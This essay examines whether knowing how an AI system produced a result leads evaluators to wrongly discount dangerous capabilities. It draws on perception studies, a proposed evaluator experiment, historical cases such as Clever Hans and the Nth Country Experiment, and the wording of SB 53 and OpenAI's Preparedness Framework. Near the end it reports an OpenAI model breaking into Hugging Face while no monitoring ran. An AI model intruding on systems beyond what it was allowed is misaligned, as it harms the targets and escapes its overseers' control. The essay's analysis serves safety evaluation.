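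Participants with a background in AI found the third robot the hardest to understand and also judged it more intelligent. One of them said that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Participants without that background took their inability to understand the robot as a sign of its intelligence. Both groups gave more credit to the machine they understood less, as the AI effect would predict, and technical training did not prevent this. However, because every robot gave some kind of commentary, the experiment cannot show whether the plain explanations lowered people's opinion of two robots or the mysterious numbers raised their opinion of the third. Participants also judged how intelligent the robots were, not how dangerous they were.

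*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 people in which those who knew more about AI found it less magical but thought it could do more. Participants took a 17-question test of their knowledge of AI, then rated how magical AI seemed and how capable it was of seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane. Each additional correct answer was associated with a magic rating 0.13 points lower on a seven-point scale and a capability rating 0.07 points higher.

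The differences are small. One standard deviation in knowledge (2.28 correct answers) corresponds to about 0.16 points of perceived capability. The survey also doesn't show that learning about AI causes the difference, since people who already think AI is capable may be more inclined to study it. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that anyone who stops seeing AI as magical must also think less of its abilities.

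The same participants also rated their fears about AI. Those who knew more were less afraid of AI, even though they thought it was more capable. An evaluator might likewise acknowledge everything a model did and still worry less after learning how it did it. A study that measured only perceived capability would not detect this. The fears in the survey were broad, such as AI turning against humans or making them obsolete, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people would underrate help with a cyberattack.

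Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of an explanation in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video explained how language models generate text, another presented the models as tools, and the third presented them as potential companions. Everyone then rated how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, from reasoning and remembering to feeling tired.

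The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 across the other groups. The mechanical explanation had no detectable effect on these ratings. It had little room to lower some of them, because participants hardly credited the models with emotions or bodily feelings. But cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, averaged 4.60 across all groups, so a substantial discount could have shown up there. People who watched the mechanical video felt more confident about using language models than people who watched no video.

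Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system. Some of the system's answers contradicted themselves. One said that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. People who had seen the mechanical video were less likely to rely on such answers. Discounting an answer because it contradicts itself is justified, and an explanation that helps people do so improves their judgment.

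The video explained how language models work in general, whereas a reviewer learns how one model produced one result. Someone who knows only that models predict the next word could not tell whether a particular attack came from a published guide. The participants were also judging what kind of mind a model has, and no practical decision depended on their answers.

### Responsibility and authorship

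The clearest evidence that knowing a mechanism can change judgment comes from research on how people judge each other. Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, gave college students and suburban residents short stories about undesirable behaviour. Each story included a background cause that was either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or experiential, such as abusive parents. When the cause was physiological, participants excused the behaviour more, were more likely to call it "automatic", and were less likely to mention willpower or character.

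However, a person can be less blameworthy without being less dangerous. Someone who attacks strangers because of a chemical imbalance may deserve less blame than someone who does so out of malice, but is no safer to meet. A reviewer who confused blame with danger would treat an automatic process as harmless because nobody would hold it responsible. Mock-jury experiments provide only partial evidence that people make this mistake. In some, neurological explanations did not make sentences more lenient, although participants rated a psychopathic offender as less dangerous after hearing one. They also thought treatment was more likely to help, which could justify the lower rating.

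Experiments on AI-written text come closer to a fair test of bias, because researchers can show people the same words with different information about their source. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, reviews several of these experiments. In one, people preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but the preference weakened when they did. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI. Trust fell less among people who already viewed AI favourably.

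*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that people who were confident in their own writing were more likely than others to lower their quality ratings when they learned that AI had helped. Disclosure also often made people's ratings of the same text vary more. Security specialists who are confident in their own skills might similarly rate an AI system's attack lower after reading the log, and a panel of them might agree less than before. But the participants in this study judged the quality of writing after learning who or what had helped to produce it, whereas a reviewer of a dangerous capability evaluation already knows that an AI system produced the result.

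### A test on evaluators

No published experiment appears to have tested whether professional evaluators change their verdict on a dangerous capability when they learn the mechanism. To test this, researchers would need to show all evaluators the same results, tell a randomly chosen group the mechanism, and ask everyone whether the capability crosses a threshold. The main difficulty is that the mechanism is often relevant, so a changed verdict would not by itself be evidence of bias. Researchers can address this by giving both groups the other facts that determine the danger.

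Suppose participants read a report that a model took control of a practice server in 9 of 20 attempts, and did about as well on a fresh set of similar servers. Novices without the model succeeded once in 20 attempts. Each attempt with the model cost $40, and every tool it used was public. The threshold is met if a novice with the model could break into servers of this type much more often than a novice without it. Half the participants also read that the model had found a published exploit and adapted it. The others read a passage about how the evaluators had configured the servers, so that the two versions are equally long and technical.

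Because the report already covers access, performance on new targets, the baseline and the cost, the added passage should not change the answer. The bias is then

$$B = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{mechanism withheld}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{mechanism disclosed})$$

where "yes" means that the participant judges the model to have reached the threshold. A positive B means that evaluators discount too much. A third version could say that the model had devised the attack without looking anything up. If more participants answered "yes" to that version than to the one without a mechanism, although the results were the same, they would be exaggerating the danger because the method impressed them.

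The experiment also needs reports in which the mechanism *should* change the verdict. In one, the model might have passed by reading an answer that the organisers had left exposed, and never have been tested on fresh servers. Without such reports, participants who ignored mechanisms would appear to have perfect judgment. With both kinds of report, researchers could see whether the same people discount too much in one kind of case and too little in the other, as the work on causal reasoning suggests they might.

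Participants should include both people who run evaluations and people who decide how to respond to the results, since the second group may see only a summary. Each person would judge several reports, with the versions mixed at random, and would never see the same result twice. The results should lie close to the threshold, because almost everyone will give the same verdict on an extreme one. Participants should also estimate the probability that a novice could succeed, so that researchers can detect changes too small to reverse a verdict. Experienced evaluators who are not told the mechanism may guess it, which would make B look smaller than it is, so researchers should ask them at the end how they thought the model had completed the task.

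The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a rough idea of the number of judgments needed in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in "yes" answers from 60% to 45%, at the standard 5% significance level, it is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.55\,\right]}{(0.60-0.45)^2} \approx 170$$

If each evaluator judged eight reports of the first kind, half with the mechanism and half without, 43 evaluators would supply enough judgments. The formula treats judgments as independent, but those from the same person are not, so the researchers would have to adjust for this and might need more people. To detect a fall of only five percentage points, they would need about 1,530 judgments in each group, or more than 380 evaluators. A small trial that found no difference could therefore rule out a large bias but not a modest one.

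## Four earlier cases, from Clever Hans to the Erdős problems

Nobody has run that experiment on evaluators, but people have often thought less of an impressive result after learning how it came about. Enough time has passed to check whether they were right in four cases: a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, a chess computer that beat the world champion, physicists who designed a nuclear weapon from published sources, and a language model that appeared to have solved open problems in mathematics.

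### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds came to a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse named Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had trained him with methods meant for children, and Hans appeared to add, read, spell, recognise musical notes and know the calendar. Thousands of people watched without spotting a signal, and Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for trickery. They found no deliberate signals and no unintended ones of any familiar kind. Many people took their report as confirmation that Hans could think, although the men had not examined that question.

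Others were sure that the horse could not, and proposed untested explanations, including fraud, smell, heat from the questioner's body and thought waves travelling from brain to brain. Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst settled the matter with experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how the questioner knew the answer in some trials but not in others. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. They then repeated each problem after sharing their numbers.

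| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word | 100% of 14 trials | 0% of 12 trials |
| Adding two numbers | 94% of 31 trials | 10% of 31 trials |

Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial together, so nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse.

He next fitted Hans with large blinders to find out whether the horse was relying on sight. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see around them, and the observers often couldn't tell whether he had succeeded. Hans scored 24% when the questioner was certainly hidden and 72% in the doubtful trials. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as hidden, which raises the score for hidden trials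 to about 53% and makes it look as if the horse didn't need to see anyone. An evaluator who tries to block a model's suspected shortcut can make the same mistake if the block is incomplete.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. Von Osten leaned forward very slightly after asking a question and raised his head slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Other successful questioners moved in the same way without realising it. Pfungst could make Hans fail by keeping still, and could make him tap any number by moving on purpose, even without asking a question.

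The discount was therefore right about arithmetic, and Pfungst justified it by removing the cue and then by supplying the cue alone. The horse's answers also had no practical use, because a person who needs to know a sum cannot supply the cue for it. This makes access the decisive question here, of the four to ask before applying a discount.

Hans could not do arithmetic, but he could detect movements that a professional animal trainer had missed. This was a remarkable ability, and Stumpf admitted that he had not believed a horse could do it. The same skill would have helped a card player against an opponent whose posture gave away a good hand, even if the player was bad at arithmetic.

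### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, and many commentators attributed its win to brute force and concluded that it had not really thought about chess. IBM encouraged this view. *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997) quotes a page on which the company said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence.

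The argument had begun a year earlier, when Kasparov won a first match against Deep Blue. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, collected scholars' reactions. The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. Douglas Hofstadter, who had once considered chess a creative pursuit like music and literature, said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, said that Deep Blue did think, because it could recognise useless lines of play and drop them. Kasparov's adviser on computers said that one could "smell" the beginnings of intelligence in it.

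In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott agreed with the critics that the machine was not intelligent. He thought it was too narrow, since it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected their argument that its search was "blind". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. We call this insight because the right position simply comes to the grandmaster's mind. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could watch it work through them one by one and would be less impressed.

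Brute force was also an incomplete account of the mechanism. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled between the two matches. Looking one move further ahead, counting each player's move separately, multiplied the number of positions by a factor b of about four or five. Doubling the speed therefore added only

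$$\frac{\log 2}{\log b} \approx 0.43 \text{ to } 0.50$$

of a move. Simon and Munakata gave most of the credit for the improvement to better chess knowledge, such as a large store of openings and the ability to value pieces differently in different kinds of position. They inferred this from the machine's play and from statements by members of its team. The machine's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), later listed both sorts of cause, including special search hardware, a complex method of evaluating positions and a database of grandmaster games. Someone who believed that only speed mattered would have had little reason to expect the second match to go differently from the first.

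Calling Deep Blue's method brute force did not change who would win at chess, and most critics understood that. According to Time's *Can Machines Think?*, nobody doubted Deep Blue's skill, although many doubted that it was a thinking machine. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a dangerous bias than its fame suggests, because the critics withdrew the word "thinking" but still acknowledged what the machine could do. A tournament organiser could have agreed that the computer relied on brute force and been just as worried that players would use one to cheat.

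Later events supported the critics' narrow point that winning at chess did not make Deep Blue a general intelligence, but they also confirmed that its victory was no fluke. Some years later, MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* noted that machines could by then play chess better than any human.

The experts described the machine more accurately than they forecast its performance. After the first match, McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commented on the second match, expected Kasparov to win easily. Simon made the opposite error in 1957, when he predicted a computer champion within ten years. He later explained that he had expected computers to match people through selective search rather than brute force.

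### The Nth Country Experiment

Searle and Hofstadter were arguing about the nature of thought, but the next case concerns severe harm. Officials at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California wanted to know whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, analysts wrote of an unspecified "Nth country" that might be the next to get the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

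Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that collects declassified records, describe how the laboratory tried to find out. In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a "credible" weapon design from unclassified literature. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the experiment lasted until the spring of 1967. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) puts the total effort at about three person-years, almost half of which the physicists spent writing reports.

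Livermore staff ran calculations and experiments for the three physicists on request, using only published techniques. They isolated the physicists from the rest of the laboratory and communicated with them only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give them the kind of cue that had guided Hans.

Officially, the experiment was a success. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited its reports, said so to government audiences, and a State Department notice called the resulting design "workable". When the story became widely known in 2003, the summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) went further, stating that three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge" could design a working atom bomb.

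Parts of that claim are too strong. Dobson's doctoral thesis was in nuclear physics, although none of the three had worked on weapons. When somebody asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of physicists with American doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which scientists in the Second World War had not known.

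The historian Alex Wellerstein doubted that anyone had shown the design would work. Wellerstein (2012) noted in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that two Livermore reviewers had found that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and thought the physicists' confidence about the size of the explosion was unwarranted. The best evidence of success he could find was Dobson's memory, decades later, of Frank telling him that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The briefing published in 2025 weakens this objection, because in it Frank states plainly that the experiment succeeded. But government censors removed the test results, so outsiders still can't judge how well the weapon would have worked.

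The experiment tests a common argument about language models, that a model which only repeats public information cannot create new danger. The physicists used only public sources, yet turning those sources into a design took unusually able people about three person-years. An assistant that cut this time to a few weeks, or let weaker physicists do the same work, would have made a real difference without revealing any secrets. The argument can therefore fail even when all the information is public, because somebody still has to find the relevant pieces, understand them and put them together.

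The US government never accepted the argument either. By law, the physicists' design was secret from the moment they produced it, even though they had derived it from unclassified sources. When officials released the documents, they withheld the list of published works the physicists consulted. Each work was available in a library, but the list would have saved a weapon designer a lot of searching.

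Livermore deliberately left the production of the nuclear material, engineering and manufacture out of the experiment, so it would also be wrong to conclude that anyone with access to a library could build a bomb. According to an estimate in one appendix, the plants needed to make the material would cost about $60 million and take several hundred people to run. The National Security Archive still regards access to this material as the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Help with the design would have been much more useful to a country that already had the material than to a small group that had no way of getting it.

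Kennedy's 15 or 20 nuclear powers did not appear, but treaties, alliances and the cost of the material could each explain that, so their absence is weak evidence about the value of design information. The experiment measured a baseline for skilled people with a library and some technical support, but without a comparison group it could not show how much any particular aid would have added. Trials in biology have since measured this for language models by giving them to some participants and not others.

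### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that records which are still open. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found answers to ten problems that the site "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, then wrote that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which the site listed as open only because Bloom did not know of the papers. Weil deleted the post.

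Bloom's correction was accurate and limited to what GPT-5 had done. Some commentators drew broader conclusions from it. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and treated the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was becoming "ever fuzzier".

The search took more than the word "scraped" suggests. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes several of the finds. One problem came from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works had cited, and GPT-5 found the solution on the first attempt from a screenshot of the problem. The answer to another followed from a more general theorem in a paper that used different vocabulary and never mentioned Erdős. A third solution was a brief remark, placed between two theorems, that depended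 on an earlier paper in German. Many mathematicians had overlooked it. In a fourth case, GPT-5 found a result about a slightly different question and supplied the short missing argument itself. Several of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI and had an interest in impressing readers, but anyone can check the old papers they cite.

The same paper contains a warning against giving the model too much credit. Two researchers asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They were excited, believing the result was new, but then learned that another mathematician had published the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without naming the source. "It was only recall" was probably the right explanation here, and specialists had missed it.

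A literature search can therefore look like a discovery, and Bloom was right to correct the record. The mistake was to treat his correction as evidence that such models would never solve open problems, or would not do so soon. Weil's post seemed to show that GPT-5 could solve them. Once Bloom explained where the solutions came from, readers should have returned to whatever they believed before the post, just as the evaluator in the earlier calculation returns to 0.30. Olson took a gloomier view, but a month later Bubeck and colleagues published four new mathematical results obtained with GPT-5, all modest and all checked by people. One could defend Olson's view by arguing that a company with real proofs would not need to boast about a search, but then the boast was a misleading sign.

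One of their co-authors, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, was more careful. He wrote that language models had become useful research partners but were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. This described the models he had used in 2025 and left open what later ones might do.

Original proofs soon followed. In January 2026, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, announced that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously", and called this evidence of a "genuine increase in capability". He also cautioned that the methods in an earlier paper by Carl Pomerance turned out to solve the problem too, although nobody had used them to do so. Scientific American later reported that AI had helped mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October. Most of these solutions came from literature searches, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original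 proof with little human input. Physics World describes another success on problem 1196, which a person obtained by prompting a language model directly.

The largest result came in November 2026, thirteen months after Weil's post. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*,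 2026). The proof was a joint achievement, but nobody could attribute it to finding a forgotten paper.

Despite these successes, AI still cannot solve every problem in mathematics. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some types of maths than others. When Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a test based on Bloom's site, 652 of the 1,217 problems there were still unsolved.

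### Accurate explanations and mistaken conclusions

In all four cases, people's explanation of the mechanism was at least partly right. Hans read cues, Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions, the physicists used public sources, and GPT-5 found old papers. People went wrong when they drew further conclusions from these explanations, such as how much danger remained or what the next machine would do.

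The cases also suggest that a discount on a fast-changing technology should be dated. Pfungst's verdict has lasted partly because no more capable version of Hans followed. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997, and language models went from finding existing proofs to producing important ones in little more than a year. A reviewer may be right that this year's model can only adapt published attacks, but anyone who relies on that finding needs to repeat the test when a new model or a better scaffold appears.

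Four famous cases can't show how often people discount wrongly, because stories become famous when somebody is embarrassingly mistaken. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 discounts, 950 sound and 50 mistaken, and people retell 1% of the sound ones and 20% of the mistaken ones. About ten of each will become well known, so about half of the famous discounts will be mistaken, although only 5% of all discounts are. The collapse of an exaggerated claim also makes a good story, as Hans and the Erdős episode show, so famous cases could either overstate or understate how often discounts are mistaken.

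We can learn even less from these cases about safety decisions. Only the Nth Country Experiment concerned severe harm, and the officials responsible for it kept the design secret. Nobody in any of the four cases removed a safeguard because they knew how a result had come about. To learn how often that happens, researchers would have to collect every evaluation report from a given period, record each discount before anyone knew whether it was right, and check it later.

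## Writing capability thresholds

In the four historical cases, people discounted a result after seeing it. People who write a capability threshold can build in the same discount in advance, because the wording determines which mechanisms count. If a threshold covers only what a model can do "by itself", a reviewer who finds web searches in the log is right to set the result aside, and any mistake is in the threshold.

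Suppose a developer sets up 20 practice servers. Novices working with a model that can search the web and run public hacking tools take control of nine. Similar novices with the same web access and tools but no model take control of six. With only a written description of each server, and no web access or tools, the model writes a working attack for one. Three thresholds would give different verdicts on these results.

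| Type of threshold | Example | Relevant result | Does the model reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Novices using the model can take control of at least 40% of such servers | 45% | Yes |
| Gain over a baseline | The model raises novices' success rate by at least 25 percentage points | 45% − 30% = 15 points | No |
| Property of the model alone | Without tools or the web, the model can write working attacks for at least 40% of such servers | 5% | No |

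If the novices without the model had taken control of only one server, the gain would be 40 points and the model would reach the gain threshold. It would still be far below the threshold for the model alone, even though the novices who used it would owe most of their success to it.

An outcome threshold saves evaluators from arguing about mechanisms, but a useless chatbot would cross it if novices could already break into 45% of the servers without help. A gain threshold avoids this problem, but evaluators then argue about the baseline. Testing the model alone is cheap, and the result doesn't change when someone publishes a better tool, so it is convenient for comparing models. But a safety threshold based on this test leaves out the web and tools, which almost every attacker has.

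### California's exclusions

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), which became law on September 29, 2025, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". Developers choose the thresholds, but the Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model is likely enough to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

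Two exclusions from this definition concern the mechanism. The first covers risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the Act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. The second covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

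The exclusion for public information covers the simplest kind of retrieval. If a model repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, the risk from that page doesn't count, whether the model remembered the page or found it online. But a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer. Without that restriction, the first company to release a dangerous answer would make it "public" for all the others. The Act doesn't address whether a model's answer becomes public information when somebody posts it on an ordinary website.

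It also doesn't define "substantially similar form". Suppose a model combines public facts from 40 papers into a plan that isn't public. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies because anyone could have read the papers. The better reading is that it doesn't apply, since legislators who wanted to exclude all public facts had no need to mention their form. The physicists at Livermore worked entirely from public sources, and on this reading their design would still have fallen outside the exclusion.

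A model that runs a published exploit against a hospital has done more than output the exploit, so the exclusion for public information doesn't settle whether the attack counts. The attack might still be excluded, because the definition covers cyberattacks only if they happen without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal supervised step by step would apparently be discounted because a person helped to produce it, however much damage the model did.

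The software exclusion applies only when the model made no material contribution. If criminals use a model to translate a ransom note and then lock a hospital's files with software they bought elsewhere, the exclusion applies because the model hardly contributed. If the model instead chose the targets and operated a public vulnerability scanner, it contributed materially even though other software did the scanning. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss a result merely because the model needed tools. The exclusion adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution. Neither passage explains how large a contribution must be to count as material, which could matter if a scaffold worked almost as well with a much weaker model.

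Both exclusions also affect incident reporting. The Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an exclusion applies, the developer doesn't have to report the harm under that heading, and it is the developer who first decides whether one applies.

The Act doesn't explain why it contains the exclusions. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exemption for public information among the changes to the bill, along with a change that merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk". The Act's opening findings come closest to giving a reason, as they mention balancing the technology's benefits against material risks and avoiding unnecessary burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier.

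Both exclusions still have a good rationale. If textbook facts counted, nearly every model that had learned chemistry would be classed as a catastrophic risk. Developers would publish the same warning for all of them, and readers would stop paying attention. The software exclusion protects a developer whose model was merely present, such as a model that summarised emails at a company whose control system failed. But the textbook argument fails when finding and combining the information is hard work, as it was at Livermore. A loose reading of "substantially similar" would then exclude help that matters.

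SB 53 also has a condition that depends on how developers made a model rather than on what it can do. The Act applies to "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. A model below that threshold is not a frontier model under the Act, however capable it is. Legislators anticipated that the definition might become outdated, and California state officials must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change it.

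### The qualifiers in OpenAI's framework

Developers' own frameworks depend just as much on individual words. The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two threshold levels. "High" capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" ones create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

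Before setting thresholds for an area such as biology, OpenAI asks whether the harm would be "net new". A harm is net new if, without frontier AI, existing tools would not let the same attacker cause it on the same scale and at the same cost. If experts can already make a weapon and a model would let novices make it, the harm is net new even if every fact is in a library. Retrieval can therefore qualify, although a reviewer might take the name to mean that a model must make possible something nobody could do before. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing these areas. A threshold that covered only harm a model "uniquely" enabled would be much harder to reach, because a reviewer could rule out a harm by pointing to any other way to cause it, however slow or expensive.

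For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The threats are known, so the model doesn't have to invent anything. "Counterfactual" means that evaluators must compare the novices with people who lack the model, and OpenAI specifies that those people have unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

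Using a fixed date as the baseline prevents a series of small gains from hiding a large one. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, and each of the next four models adds five percentage points. Novices using the fourth model succeed 30% of the time, a gain of 20 points over 2021, but an evaluator who always used the previous model as the baseline would never measure a gain of more than five.

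A fixed date can also produce a different result from California's exclusion. If a model repeats a laboratory guide published in 2024, SB 53 excludes that help because the guide is publicly accessible. OpenAI's wording could still count it, because the guide was not available in 2021. The fixed date is useful for tracking how much danger has grown since 2021, but less useful for judging what would change if a developer withheld one model, because the guide would remain online.

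"Meaningful" and "significantly" have no numbers attached. Two evaluators could agree that a model raised novices' success rate from 30% to 45% and still disagree about whether the assistance was meaningful. A reviewer who is unimpressed by retrieval could judge the assistance not meaningful for that reason, without saying so.

OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds are more explicit about mechanisms. A model can reach High by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", even if its methods aren't original. A "tool-augmented model" reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies given only a high-level goal.

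Under this wording, a reviewer can't discount a Critical result because the model used tools, but can discount one in which a human expert intervened or the model exploited only published flaws using familiar methods. OpenAI says it requires novelty because new methods are scarce and unpredictable, and so generally pose the most serious threat. That is a reasonable basis for separating two levels of danger, as long as nobody treats failure to reach Critical as evidence of safety. A model below that threshold could still help a criminal break into hundreds of unpatched hospitals through published flaws.

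In August 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, restated the threshold without the words "tool-augmented". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access", so the omission did not mean that only the bare model counted.

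The August announcement also shows that the effect of discounting a result depends on the burden of proof. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra was at the Critical level, but tightened its controls because it could not rule this out. Under that rule, a reviewer who thinks a result depended on an unrealistic tool has to show that the model would have failed without it. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra had reached the threshold, that suspicion alone might have delayed the stronger controls.

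OpenAI said on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thought that the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said that no monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. In this case a low estimate left a safeguard switched off, although nothing in Pachocki's account suggests that knowing the mechanism caused the low estimate.

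### The dispute over perplexity

Three months later, Pachocki proposed a yardstick that doesn't refer to any harmful task. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

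Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and p is the probability the model assigned to each correct token, given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

The figures Pachocki published describe models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict a very large amount of text. He thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence this stage creates. Pachocki predicted "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

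Pachocki admitted that he didn't know what the new capabilities would be, and that developers might not be testing for them. This is the best argument for his yardstick, perplexity. An evaluator can detect a dangerous capability only after thinking of it, building a test and eliciting the model's best performance. Measuring perplexity requires none of these steps, and no reviewer can dismiss the result by pointing to web searches in a log.

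The measure can also reveal a change in pace. OpenAI reported results for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal reports the figures.

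| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

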